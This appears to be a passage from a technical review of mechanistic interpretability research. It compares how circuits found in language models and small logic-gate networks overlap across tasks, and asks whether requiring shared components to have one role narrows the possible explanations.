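These counts are based on the size of a head's output, but a large output may not affect the answer. Pandey's causal tests on Gemma-2-2B gave conflicting results. Setting all the shared heads to zero raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 28% to 81%, but accuracy at judging facts only went from 69% to 70%. By this test, the heads do not serve both tasks. Patching suggested that they do. On the factual task, patching a connection from a shared head restored, on average, 355 times as much of the normal difference as patching one from another head. Both results make sense if the shared heads carry a signal that something is false, and the model has other ways to judge facts when those heads are removed.

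Even a large causal overlap between tasks does not show that the shared heads play the same role in each. Pandey also tested prompts about contested opinions, which have no right answer. Many of the same heads were important for these prompts, but their outputs pointed in a direction nearly orthogonal to the one for factual errors.

### Circuits that serve every task

Li and Subramani directly tested whether a circuit is specific to its task. They used six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, identifying indirect objects, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and answering school science questions, with an easy set and a hard set counted as separate tasks. They studied two Gemma 2 models, two Llama 3.2 models and Qwen3-4B, all with two to four billion parameters.

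Patching every component separately on thousands of prompts would take too long, so they used two methods that estimate all the effects at once. The first, *EAP-IG* (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), compares each component's output $a_c$ on an original prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $\tilde{x}$. It multiplies the difference by a gradient, which measures how sensitive the right answer's score $L$ is to that output:

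$$\text{score}(c) = \big(a_c(\tilde{x}) - a_c(x)\big) \cdot \overline{\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c}}$$

The bar denotes an average over five points between the two prompts, because the gradient at a single point can be misleading. The other method, *RelP* (relevance patching), uses a similar product but replaces the gradient with a signal computed using rules for passing credit backwards through the layers.

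For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the top 10% of components as that prompt's circuit. A component entered the task's circuit if it appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. They then tested the task circuits on 200 other prompts. They repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons as the units. Each model has between 229,376 and 350,208 of these neurons.

In the table, *recurrence* is the share of a typical prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers. Li and Subramani call this reuse, though it compares prompts within one task. *Extra damage* is how much more accuracy the model loses without the task's circuit than without a random set of the same size and mix of components, as a share of its normal accuracy.

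| Units and method | Recurrence (median) | Extra damage (mean) | Specificity gap (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

The component circuits recurred from prompt to prompt, and under EAP-IG, removing them hurt performance much more than removing a random set. But removing another task's circuit hurt almost as much as removing the task's own. The gap between these two effects was larger under RelP because of the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. It was close to zero in the other three models. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred across prompts. The results held when the researchers replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros.

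MLP blocks account for much of the high recurrence and overlap. They made up 93.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in one Gemma model and 98.5% in the other. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and the top 10% of its 234 components is 24. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 must share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard index of at least about 85%. High recurrence and overlap are therefore almost guaranteed once the method ranks MLP blocks above attention heads. The circuits for logical expressions and indirect objects were identical in these models.

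The specificity gap is also hard to interpret there, because zeroing nearly every MLP block would probably ruin performance on any task. This is less of a concern for Llama and Qwen, where attention heads made up more than half of every EAP-IG circuit and the gap was still at most 2.7 points.

Recurrence also does not show that a circuit is the mechanism for a task. Li and Subramani followed another model, OLMo-2-1B, through its training on about four trillion tokens. The components that appeared in at least 95% of prompt circuits reached their largest share of each circuit, 44% to 67%, within the first 32 billion tokens. The model was still near chance on addition and the multiple-choice tasks at that point, so the same components recurred before the model had much ability to do these tasks.

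They also separated the components that two tasks shared from those that only one task used. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing components found in only one task's circuit mostly hurt other tasks as much as that task. Addition was again the exception: removing the components found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

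### What a universal component can rule out

The one-role rule works best with a component that both tasks require. MLP blocks that every task requires come close to meeting this condition, but any role that fits addition, science questions and indirect objects has to be very broad, so it is unlikely to contradict any explanation of a single task.

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which is little help in working out what it contributes. Another sent most of its attention to the body of the prompt, especially the digits in addition problems and the names in indirect object sentences. The description "attends to the words that matter for the task" would fit this head on every task, so it could hardly count as evidence against any account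 of how the model adds numbers or chooses names.

Smaller units, such as neurons and learned features, could have more definite roles, but circuits share them less often. Neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, except those for the two sets of science questions. Learned features in Gemma 2 2B showed a similar pattern. On the indirect object task, removing the features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own top features sharply lowered the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. If so, feature-level explanations of different prompts may share few of the parts that determine the answer, even within one task.

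Li and Subramani criticise earlier work, including that of Merullo and colleagues, for treating shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm without checking whether every task needs them. The criticism of the method is fair, but general-purpose MLP blocks can't explain the 78% overlap between two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, because Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads in that comparison. Merullo and colleagues also had evidence about what the heads did. The mover heads are useful for the argument because only some tasks rely on them.

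Li and Subramani also acknowledge that sharing may be a strength of the model rather than a defect of the method. Training may produce general operations that many tasks use, such as retrieving information from earlier in a text. Premise 2 would then be true in an interesting sense, but counting shared blocks would not identify those operations.

### When the method matters more than the task

The two discovery methods often identified different components as important, and changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. For the same model and task, EAP-IG and RelP produced component circuits with an average Jaccard index of 0.23. The circuits EAP-IG produced for two different tasks had an average of 0.56.

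An overlap figure is difficult to interpret on its own because it depends partly on the method used to find the circuits. If a researcher uses the same method for both tasks, a bias in that method (toward MLP blocks or certain layers, say) can make the circuits look alike. Different methods can produce circuits that look dissimilar even when the tasks use the same mechanism. The two methods' rankings of the components had a correlation of only 0.36, and it is unclear which method is closer to the truth.

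Disagreement between attribution methods also weakens the consistency requirement in practice. If EAP-IG includes a component in both tasks' circuits and RelP includes it in neither, a conflict between the component's roles would count against the pair of explanations under EAP-IG but would never arise under RelP. A researcher could guard against this by applying the requirement only to components that both methods select, or that direct ablation confirms affect both tasks.

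### Arithmetic and language

Kisako and colleagues also used EAP-IG, but they compared edges and ran each task's circuit on other tasks. They found much clearer divisions. Their ten tasks included three-term calculations in numerals ("2 * 1 + 3") and in words ("two times one plus three"), spelling out an expression without calculating it, and purely linguistic tasks such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". For most results, they defined a circuit as the top 2.5% of edges.

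Edge overlap was low for most pairs of tasks. It was relatively high between the two calculation tasks, and between spelling out an expression and turning the words back into numerals. The circuits for calculating and for spelling out the same expression were not especially similar. Overlap seems to depend more on what the model has to do than on the symbols in the prompt. Cross-task faithfulness showed the same pattern more clearly, and arithmetic circuits generally did badly on linguistic tasks.

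They also tried to give the two domains the best chance of sharing a mechanism by using two tasks that both require the model to work out a nested structure. In one, the model had to identify which part of an expression to calculate first, and in the other, the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. Neither task's circuit could perform the other task.

This fits earlier work by Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), who compared a broader range of formal tasks, which test knowledge of language itself, and functional tasks, which test what a model can do with language. Kisako and colleagues took their three purely linguistic tasks from that study and cite it as evidence that formal and functional abilities need not rely on the same internal representations.

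These results seem to conflict with Li and Subramani's finding of heavy overlap between addition and science questions. Part of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. Arithmetic and grammar could use the same MLP blocks but different connections between them, which would produce high node overlap and low edge overlap. The interventions also differ. Zeroing a block removes everything it does, including work that every prompt needs. In the faithfulness test, edges outside the circuit keep their values from the corrupted prompt, so any work that is the same for both prompts continues. That test is therefore better at detecting what is specific to a task.

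Testing one task's circuit on another task also has a weakness, because the result depends on the circuit's size. The entire network has a perfect score on every task, and any sufficiently large circuit will contain parts that other tasks need. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for spelling out expressions did reasonably well on calculations at the 2.5% size. When Kisako and colleagues repeated the test in Qwen3-8B with the smallest circuits that scored 0.85 on their own task, transfer from the spelling circuits fell. They suspect that the larger circuits had included edges their own task didn't need.

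They also warn that low edge overlap doesn't prove independence, because a few powerful edges may support several tasks. Chen and colleagues likewise found nearly disjoint circuits in GPT-2 that shared a few edges, and those edges accounted for most of the circuits' effect.

The two calculation tasks may be the most useful pair for the argument from shared components. Their circuits overlap even though their prompts use different words, so a role such as "responds to digits" could fit a shared component on one task but not the other, while "represents a quantity" could fit it on both. Kisako and colleagues did not assign roles to individual components, so nobody has yet tested such roles on their circuits.

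### Judging in two formats

Developers often use language models to grade the output of other models, and the grades can depend on the format of the question. Gemma-3-12B, for example, gave two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake a similarity rating of 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) looks for the source of such inconsistencies by tracing circuits in five models for five judging tasks, including grammaticality, similarity of meaning and the sentiment of reviews.

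In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two of these tasks shared about half or more of their components when each circuit had 200 edges, but edge overlap was substantially lower. In two larger models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-14B, edge overlap was lower still, though the circuits used largely the same components. Feldhus and colleagues think these larger models have several equivalent routes for a judgement, so the strongest edges vary while the components stay the same.

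They compared the edge overlaps with two reference points. Random edges gave an overlap of 0.5% to 6.8%. For an upper limit, they split the prompts of one task in half and traced a circuit from each half. In Gemma-3-12B, the two circuits for reviews shared 22.4% of their edges, and the two for rating chatbot responses shared 25.6%. An overlap of 20% between different tasks would therefore be close to the most that this search could find. Bayat Makou and colleagues likewise found almost as much overlap between word-frequency bands as between repeated searches on one band.

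The researchers call the components shared by the rating and yes-or-no circuits the *Latent Evaluator*. Removing it made the models' ratings collapse. To check whether the removal had simply broken the models, they also tested factual knowledge and compared the damage with that from removing random sets with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. In four of the five models, removing the Latent Evaluator did less damage than removing the random sets on all but one of the knowledge tests. In Gemma-3-12B it did more damage, and accuracy on clinical questions fell from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% after random removals.

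This is good evidence that the shared part is not simply whatever the model needs most, but weaker evidence that it is specific to judging. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the shared part still lowered accuracy on clinical questions from 78% to 48%. The shared part in that model consisted of one attention head and nine MLP blocks, and in three of the other models it contained no heads.

The random sets were also a lenient comparison, because they could come from any layer, including early blocks that all later ones depend on. In Qwen2.5-14B, removing just two random blocks left clinical accuracy at an average of 63%, with a standard deviation of 31 points over three trials. The effect evidently depended heavily on which blocks were removed. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in Pythia-410M by matching their random sets layer by layer.

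Feldhus and colleagues also tested whether the shared components carry the same information in both formats. They recorded the components' outputs on a prompt that called for a rating of 5 and inserted them into a yes-or-no prompt whose natural answer was negative. In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer to positive in at least 99% of cases on three tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, it did so in at most 25% of cases on any task. In Gemma-3-27B, it did so in 96.8% of cases for similarity of meaning and at most 5.3% on the other tasks.

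Two formats can therefore share components whose outputs are not interchangeable. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this mostly to later, format-specific heads that fail to pass the judgement on. Part of their evidence is that changing a shared component's output along a single direction still shifts the answer. They acknowledge that the pattern in the shared components may itself depend on the format. If so, an explanation that gave those components the same role in both formats would be wrong, however high the overlap.

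## Whether more tasks leave fewer explanations

Premise 4 is that some explanations that pass every test on one task are incompatible with every explanation of another. For example, the colour prompts ruled out "copies people's names" as the role of the mover heads. But one rejected explanation doesn't show what share of the acceptable explanations a second task rules out. Measuring that requires counting all the acceptable explanations before and after adding the second task, which so far is possible only in very small networks.

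### Networks that compute several gates

After counting the explanations of networks that compute XOR, Méloux and colleagues trained similar networks to compute up to six logic gates at once. Each network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons, and one output per gate, so all the gates had to share the hidden neurons. The team drew the gates at random from AND, OR, XOR, implication (which is 0 only when the first input is 1 and the second is 0), and the negations of these four. They expected that a network computing more gates would use its neurons more efficiently, and perhaps rely on a smaller part of itself for each gate.

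They searched for explanations of each output separately and averaged the counts over the gates. The number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and the decline was statistically significant whether the search started from circuits or from algorithms. The counts did not change significantly beyond four gates.

The list of gates may help explain why the decline stopped. Any five gates on it must include at least one gate and its negation. The output layer can produce the negation from the same hidden neurons by reversing the signs of its weights, so the later gates may need little extra computation in the hidden layers. Méloux and colleagues did not test this.

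*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, also used small networks trained on Boolean tasks to study which conditions produce many equivalent circuits. As in the study by Méloux and colleagues, wider hidden layers led to more circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on large weights, correlated only weakly with uniqueness. Task complexity was a much better predictor. Networks trained on simpler tasks converged on one causal pathway but had more redundant circuits.

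This fits the decline that Méloux and colleagues found, if computing several gates counts as a more complex task than computing one. It also suggests that if many of the circuits for a simple task are redundant versions of one pathway, adding gates may mostly remove near-duplicates. The number of circuits would then fall much more than the real disagreement between explanations.

### Changing the network or constraining its explanations

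The multi-gate experiment doesn't yet test Premise 4, because a network that learns another gate ends up with different weights, so its explanations of XOR are explanations of a different network. Méloux and colleagues also counted each output's explanations separately, without checking whether they agreed with those of any other output. The consistency requirement, by contrast, rules out some explanations of a network without changing the network.

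Changes in training can alter the counts of circuits and readings even without a second task or a consistency requirement. In networks that computed a single gate, adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6. The total number of readings rose from 107,000 to 285,000 because each remaining circuit had more of them.

Training on a second task can also change what a network can do. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, and the models failed on longer numbers. When the team also trained them on parts of the addition procedure, such as marking where a carry occurs, with numbers of up to 32 digits, some could add longer numbers. Training on an unrelated task with long inputs, copying the first number, did not help. Results varied considerably with the random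 starting weights.

Cai and colleagues also report initial evidence that this transfer goes along with reuse of the same attention heads. If so, joint training may produce some of the sharing that Premise 2 describes. That could interest a developer who wants a network that is easier to explain, but for someone studying a finished model such as GPT-2, only the effect of the requirement matters.

### The missing experiment

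A researcher could separate the two effects with the tools that Méloux and colleagues already have:

1. Train one network on several gates, then leave its weights alone.
2. For each output, list every circuit that gets all the answers right and every consistent reading of it.
3. Pick one output, such as XOR, and keep only the explanations that agree with at least one explanation of a second output about every neuron they share.
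4. Bring in a third output, then a fourth, and each time keep only the explanations of XOR that fit into a combination in which all the outputs agree.

If $E_i$ is the set of acceptable explanations of output $i$, the share of the explanations of XOR that remain after $k$ outputs is

$$s_k = \frac{\big|\{e_1 \in E_1 : e_1, e_2, \dots, e_k \text{ all agree for some } e_2 \in E_2, \dots, e_k \in E_k\}\big|}{|E_1|}$$

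This share starts at 1 and cannot rise, because each additional output adds a condition. The experiment would show how far it falls. If the share stayed near 1 while networks trained on more gates had fewer explanations, training alone would have caused the decline in explanations.

The worked example with 45,543 readings suggests that the count is feasible. Two outputs with that many readings each would give about two billion pairs, but a program would not have to compare every pair. Whether two readings agree depends only on which of the six hidden neurons they include and which gates they assign to those neurons, so the program could group readings that match on both.

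The XOR circuit with 24 readings illustrates a possible result of the count. Half of the readings treat its first hidden neuron as a NAND gate and half as a NOR gate. Suppose the network had a second output that computed AND, and every acceptable circuit for AND relied on this neuron alone in the first hidden layer. AND must distinguish one active input from two, but a NOR gate outputs 0 in both cases, so only the NAND reading would be acceptable for the second output. Requiring the neuron to have the same reading in both circuits would then remove 12 of the 24 readings of the XOR circuit. If the second output computed OR through this neuron instead, the requirement would remove the other 12.

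If the network had both of these extra outputs, no reading of the XOR circuit would remain. AND and OR divide the neuron's three activation levels at different points, so no two-valued gate can describe both uses. Since the network would still work correctly, the empty joint set would be a reason to allow three-valued roles.

The experiment also needs a comparison with random weights. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations even in untrained networks that happened to compute a gate, so a researcher could look for untrained networks that happen to compute two gates and measure $s_2$ in them.

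Even if the number of explanations falls steeply in such a small network, it might not in a large one. If every circuit uses at least two of the three neurons in a hidden layer, any two circuits must share a neuron. Few explanations could then be exempt from the requirement because they share nothing with explanations of the other outputs. GPT-2 has far more components, so its circuits could overlap very little.

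### Joint searches in language models

A brief search of papers published since June 2025 found no study that ran this test on a language model. Researchers can't list every possible explanation of such a model, but they could collect a sample by repeating a circuit search many times on each of two tasks. They would then assign roles to the components and count the pairs of explanations, one from each task, that agree. The sample would exaggerate how many explanations the requirement excludes, because it might miss the only explanation on the other task that agrees with a given candidate. Assigning roles to the components of dozens of circuits would also take a lot of mostly manual work.

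*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the closest result, from searches for a single circuit on a mixture of prompts from two tasks. These circuits were about as faithful to each task as circuits found on that task alone. Yet the two tasks did not seem to share a mechanism, since the arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness score of −0.17 on the other task, and the other task's circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Across the pairs of tasks, models and search methods, 88% to 99% of the edges in the mixed circuit also appeared in at least one of the two separate circuits, and the mixed circuit included edges from both.

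A researcher can often satisfy the one-circuit rule by putting two unrelated circuits together and calling the result one circuit, just as an "or" can join two unrelated roles. The rule therefore excludes little unless it comes with a limit on the circuit's size or a check that the tasks use the same parts.

### Theorems about shared features

The closest thing to a proof that more tasks leave fewer explanations comes from representation learning, which studies how networks turn raw inputs into useful features. Méloux and colleagues note that the search for mechanistic explanations resembles representation learning, but warn that uniqueness there may require strong and perhaps unrealistic constraints.

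In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) assume that every input $x$ has $m$ true features $f(x)$, such as the size and position of an object in an image. Each task has its own weights $W$, and its labels depend on the weighted sum $Wf(x)$. A learner receives only the inputs and labels and has to find features $\hat f(x)$ that work for all the tasks.

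Accurate predictions are not enough to identify the true features. If $f(x) = L\hat f(x)$ for some invertible matrix $L$, then

$$Wf(x) = (WL)\,\hat f(x)$$

so the learned features predict the labels equally well once the weights change from $W$ to $WL$. For example, the learner could replace size and position with their sum and their difference. But a task that depends only on size would then need both learned features, because size is half the sum plus half the difference. A task that depends only on position would need both as well. A learner who may use only one feature for each of these tasks has to recover size and position separately.

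The theorem generalises this example. It covers a learner who predicts the labels as well as possible on every task and never uses more features for a task than the task really depends on. Under certain assumptions, each learned feature must be one of the true features multiplied by a constant. The order of the features and their scales remain unknown, which does no harm. The main assumptions are:

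- Different weighted sums lead to different distributions of labels.
- The true features vary enough between inputs, and the weights vary enough between tasks, that neither is confined to a space of fewer than $m$ dimensions.
- Among tasks that depend on the same features, the weights vary so that they almost never cancel exactly when the features are mixed.
- For every feature $j$, the tasks that don't depend on $j$ together depend on all the other features.

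With $S$ for the set of features that a task depends on, the last assumption is

$$\bigcup_{S \,:\, j \notin S} S = \{1, \dots, m\} \setminus \{j\}$$

The theorem also assumes infinitely many tasks. It doesn't require the true features to be statistically independent, so size and position may be correlated.

The proof counts how often the tasks use each feature. A learned feature may contribute to several true ones, as the sum of size and position did. Because the weights don't cancel, every task that depends on any of those true features must use the learned one. Since $L$ is invertible, each learned feature can be paired with a different true feature that it contributes to. The tasks must then use each learned feature at least as often as its partner. The limit on the number of features per task rules out any additional uses, so a task that doesn't depend on the partner can't use the learned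 feature. By the last assumption, such tasks together depend on every other true feature, so the learned feature can contribute only to its partner.

This is why each task must depend on few features and why the tasks must differ. If every task depended on every feature, mixing the features would not increase the number each task needs. If two features always appeared together in tasks, their sum and difference would work just as well as the originals. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that without the assumption that tasks differ, some groups of features would remain mixed while others were separated.

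A few tasks may not be enough to identify the true features, even if the tasks depend on the right combinations of them. Lachapelle and colleagues give a counterexample with three features and three tasks, each of which adds two of the features and ignores the third. These tasks satisfy the last assumption, but each can also be computed from only two features in a set that mixes the true ones. For example, the sum of the first two true features equals twice the first mixed feature plus twice the third, because the weight on the second mixed feature happens to cancel.

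They also calculate how many tasks it takes to satisfy the last assumption when each task depends on each feature independently with probability $p$. With $T$ tasks, the probability that the assumption fails is at most

$$m(m-1)\big(1 - p(1-p)\big)^T$$

With 100 features and a 5% chance of each, this bound drops below 1% at 284 tasks. Fewer tasks might be enough in practice, but Kisako and colleagues, for example, compared circuits for only ten.

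### A penalty for unshared features

Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning*, prove a related result that doesn't require the learner to know the number of features. They assume that independent factors generate the inputs through a smooth function with a smooth inverse, that each task depends on a subset of the factors, and that there are no duplicate features. For each factor, two random tasks must also have some chance of sharing only that factor or of differing over it. With unlimited data, the learner can then recover every factor separately, but only up to a transformation of that factor, so size might come back as the logarithm of size. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023) treats independent factors as a special case, which suggests that the independence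 assumption is not essential.

Fumero and colleagues trained networks with one penalty for using many features on a task and another for not sharing features across tasks. Together, the penalties resemble the economy rule, except that they shape the network during training. On artificial images with known factors, networks trained without the penalties were about as accurate, but their features matched those factors much less closely.

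The penalty for an extra feature is as hard to set here as $\lambda$ was in the economy rule. In tests on computer-generated images, Lachapelle and colleagues recovered the true features well at some strengths of their sparsity penalty, but they left open how to choose the strength when the true features are unknown. Accuracy on new examples can't identify the right strength, because the wrong features may predict just as well.

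### What the theorems imply for circuits

The conditions on tasks suggest that the most useful tasks to compare depend on few components and share some but not all of them. Lachapelle and colleagues' last assumption fails for any component that every task uses, such as the MLP blocks that Li and Subramani found in the circuits for all six of their tasks. By the same reasoning, adding a task that uses exactly the same heads as an earlier one may narrow the explanations very little.

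The guarantee doesn't carry over to a model such as GPT-2. Lachapelle and colleagues' theorem covers labels that depend on a weighted sum of features, which at best describes a network's last step. A circuit also has intermediate steps, and the theorem doesn't determine which heads feed which. It also doesn't resolve the most common disagreements about heads, because it concerns how to divide activations into features, and a transformer's heads are separate units from the start. The theorem is more relevant to explanations that use learned features.

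The theorems also don't apply to the network with two copies, where the economy rule chose the wrong explanation. In that network, $A$ and $B$ always have the same value. Fumero and colleagues exclude duplicates explicitly, and Lachapelle and colleagues exclude this case indirectly, because two features that are always equal don't vary in enough dimensions.

They can't support Premise 3 either, because both assume a version of it, namely that there is one set of true features that mean the same thing in every task. Fumero and colleagues doubt that real data meet their conditions, and add that a single set of true factors may not be well defined.

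### Combining circuits for simple operations

Researchers can also compare a task with the simpler tasks it is built from. Suppose a network reverses a string and then repeats the last symbol, using the same components for each step that it uses when doing that step alone. Correct explanations of the two steps should then combine into an explanation of the whole task, and researchers could reject candidates that don't combine.

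Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, took a step in this direction with a transformer of about 58 million parameters that they had trained to edit strings. It learned ten operations, six of which work on a single string. Given A B C D, these six produce:

| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| copy | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | D C B A |
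| swap | D B C A |
| shift | B C D A |

The other four operations join two strings or delete one of them. The model was right more than 95% of the time on the six operations in the table and 83% to 99% of the time on the rest.

For each operation, the team used gradient descent to learn which neuron activations to keep, with penalties for keeping too many and for departing from the full model's output. They set the remaining activations to their averages. They tested the method on small transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from handwritten code, and it recovered every neuron in the known circuits. This is good evidence that the method works when the right circuit is known, but weaker evidence that it works on a trained network, where several circuits may pass the same test.

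The circuits overlapped in some of the expected ways. The copy circuit was the smallest and lay largely inside the others. The circuits for echo, repeat and swap could also copy strings, but the copy circuit did poorly on the other operations. On the swap task, the copy circuit scored 0.64 out of 1 for matching the full model across all symbols, mostly because of symbols that are the same whether the string is copied or swapped. On the symbols that differ, it scored only 0.01.

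Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. The largest circuit kept 39% of the activations, and two random sets of that size would have an index of about 0.24, so some of this overlap may be due to chance. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, but they did worse on one another's tasks than many pairs with less overlap.

Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that appeared in either one. The merged circuits gained some abilities and lost others:

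| Circuits merged | Tested on | Accuracy alone | Accuracy merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeat, reverse | echo | both fail | 78% |
| swap, reverse | shift | both lower than merged | 33% |
| repeat, reverse | copy | 90%, 0% | 80% |
| swap, reverse | reverse | 27%, 96% | 45% |

The success on echo is the most striking result, but it has several possible explanations. Echo outputs the string followed by its last symbol, so the repeat circuit could supply the string and the reverse circuit, which outputs the last symbol first, could supply the final symbol. Mondorf and colleagues suggest instead that merging shifts the activations towards a state in which the model can perform one of its other operations. Or the repeat circuit may have lacked only a few neurons that echo needs, and the merger happened to add them. Adding the same number of random neurons to the repeat circuit would help test this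 last possibility.

The losses make composition hard to use as a test for rejecting circuits. Merging the reverse circuit with the swap circuit kept every part of the reverse circuit, but accuracy on reversing strings fell from 96% to 45%. The reverse circuit evidently depends on the other activations being held at their averages. Two circuits can therefore fail to combine even if each is faithful on its own, and rejecting one for this reason might be a mistake. Mondorf and colleagues also found that setting activations to zero instead of their averages produced noticeably different circuits, so the choice of ablation could decide which pairs combine. The search on mixed prompts in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* may have avoided such losses because it selected edges for both tasks together.

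In the main experiments, the team tested each merged circuit on other single operations, but not on the nested instructions in the model's training data, which apply one operation to the result of another. A stronger test would start with several faithful circuits for each operation and try every pair on the nested instructions. If some circuits failed with every partner, under more than one ablation method, that would be direct evidence that a compound task can rule out explanations that its component operations allow.

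## Whether a component has one role

According to Premise 3, explanations of different tasks must agree about the components they share. The best argument for it is that the network doesn't change between tasks. GPT-2 applies the same weights to a sentence about Matthew and Robert as to a question about the colour of a pencil, so each attention head computes the same function of the residual stream in both cases. If two explanations give the head different roles, they seem to describe one function in incompatible ways.

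The weights also contain much information about what a head does. They determine everything it can do, while any one set of prompts brings out only part of it. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) estimates from the weights alone how well a head carries out relations such as mapping a country to its capital, and compares the estimates with the head's output when the model runs. For words without context, the correlation was 0.98 for capitals and 0.97 for copying names. With other text around the words, it fell to 0.88 and 0.70.

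### One function, two descriptions

A researcher who tests the absolute value function only on positive numbers could conclude that it returns its input unchanged, while another who tests it only on negative numbers could conclude that it reverses the sign. Both are describing the same function, and both are right about the numbers they tried.

The same can happen with a shared component. Let $f_c$ be the function that component $c$ computes, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the inputs it receives on the prompts of two tasks. Tests on the two tasks may then support two roles:

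$$f_c(x) \approx r_1(x)\ \text{ for } x \in D_1, \qquad f_c(x) \approx r_2(x)\ \text{ for } x \in D_2$$

This evidence can be inconsistent only about inputs in both $D_1$ and $D_2$. There may be no such inputs, because a head's input is the residual stream at every position it can attend to, which is very different for a story about two friends and a list of household objects.

The unchanged weights therefore prove only that each component computes one function. Premise 3 also requires that one role, simple enough to be useful, describe that function on every task. Absolute value has such a role, since "returns the distance from zero" covers both positive and negative inputs. A function that returned the absolute value of even numbers and the last digit of odd ones would also be a single function, but describing it would require listing the two cases.

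### Either-or roles

Listing the cases always works. From any two roles that pass the tests on their own tasks, a researcher can build a third that passes on both, as long as the tasks give the component different inputs:

$$r(x) = \begin{cases} r_1(x) & \text{if } x \in D_1 \\ r_2(x) & \text{if } x \in D_2 \end{cases}$$

"Copies names or colours" is a role of this kind. If researchers accept all such roles, every explanation of one task is consistent with every explanation of the other, so the consistency requirement excludes no explanations.

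Requiring a component to have one role across tasks rules out explanations only if there is a limit on how complicated a role may be. Let $K(r)$ be the length of a role $r$ in some agreed vocabulary, and let $k$ be the greatest length allowed. Two explanations conflict about a component if no role with $K(r) \le k$ passes the tests on both tasks. The number of explanations that survive depends on $k$ as well as on the network, because no explanations conflict when $k$ is high, and even correct ones conflict when it is very low.

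Whether a component seems to have one role can also depend on the vocabulary used to describe it. If English had one word for "name or colour", "copies names or colours" would be no longer than "copies names". *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) found that around 5 to 15 heads frequently responded to each type of grammatical relation between words, and that different relations shared some of these heads. The paper suggests that the linguists' categories may not be separate categories for the model. If so, a head that seems to have two roles when described in linguists' terms could have a single role in terms that fit the model better.

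One possible justification for a limit is statistical. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that when the data don't settle which explanation is right, the chance of finding a spurious one that fits grows with the number and complexity of the candidates. A role with enough cases would fit even a head with random weights. This is a reason to have some limit, but it doesn't determine where to set it, and it isn't evidence that components in trained networks are simple.

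A more specific reason is that the two roles predict different things. "Copies the token it attends to" implies that a mover head will also copy "elephant", whereas "copies names or colours" implies that it won't, or leaves the matter open. If researchers test the head and find that it also copies animals, numbers and verbs, the general role has passed tests it could have failed. If it copies only names and colours, the either-or role was right, and a strict limit would have excluded it. This suggests treating the limit as provisional, so that researchers start with the shortest role that fits and add a case only when an experiment shows that it is needed.

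Much of the evidence suggests that training does not usually give each component one simple job. The case for a limit would be strongest if it did.

### Heads with unrelated jobs

Researchers call a neuron or head *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*. A network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions be almost perpendicular. The features then interfere slightly, which does little harm if few are present at once. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two because a neuron can be polysemantic for other reasons, such as when features are exactly perpendicular but their directions don't line up with single neurons.

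Superposition makes reuse weaker evidence that a component has a common role across tasks. Li and Subramani point out that two tasks that rely on different features of the same head or MLP block will share that component. The two circuits would overlap even if the tasks had nothing else in common.

*Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that makes the next item in a sequence more likely, such as "Second" after "First", and also completes acronyms. Both behaviours can apply to the same text, since either "Second" or "FLC" could follow "the First Limited Corporation". The paper called this the cleanest case of polysemantic behaviour found in a language model up to then. Someone who studied only number sequences would have called it a successor head, which was correct for those prompts, but would have missed that it also completes acronyms.

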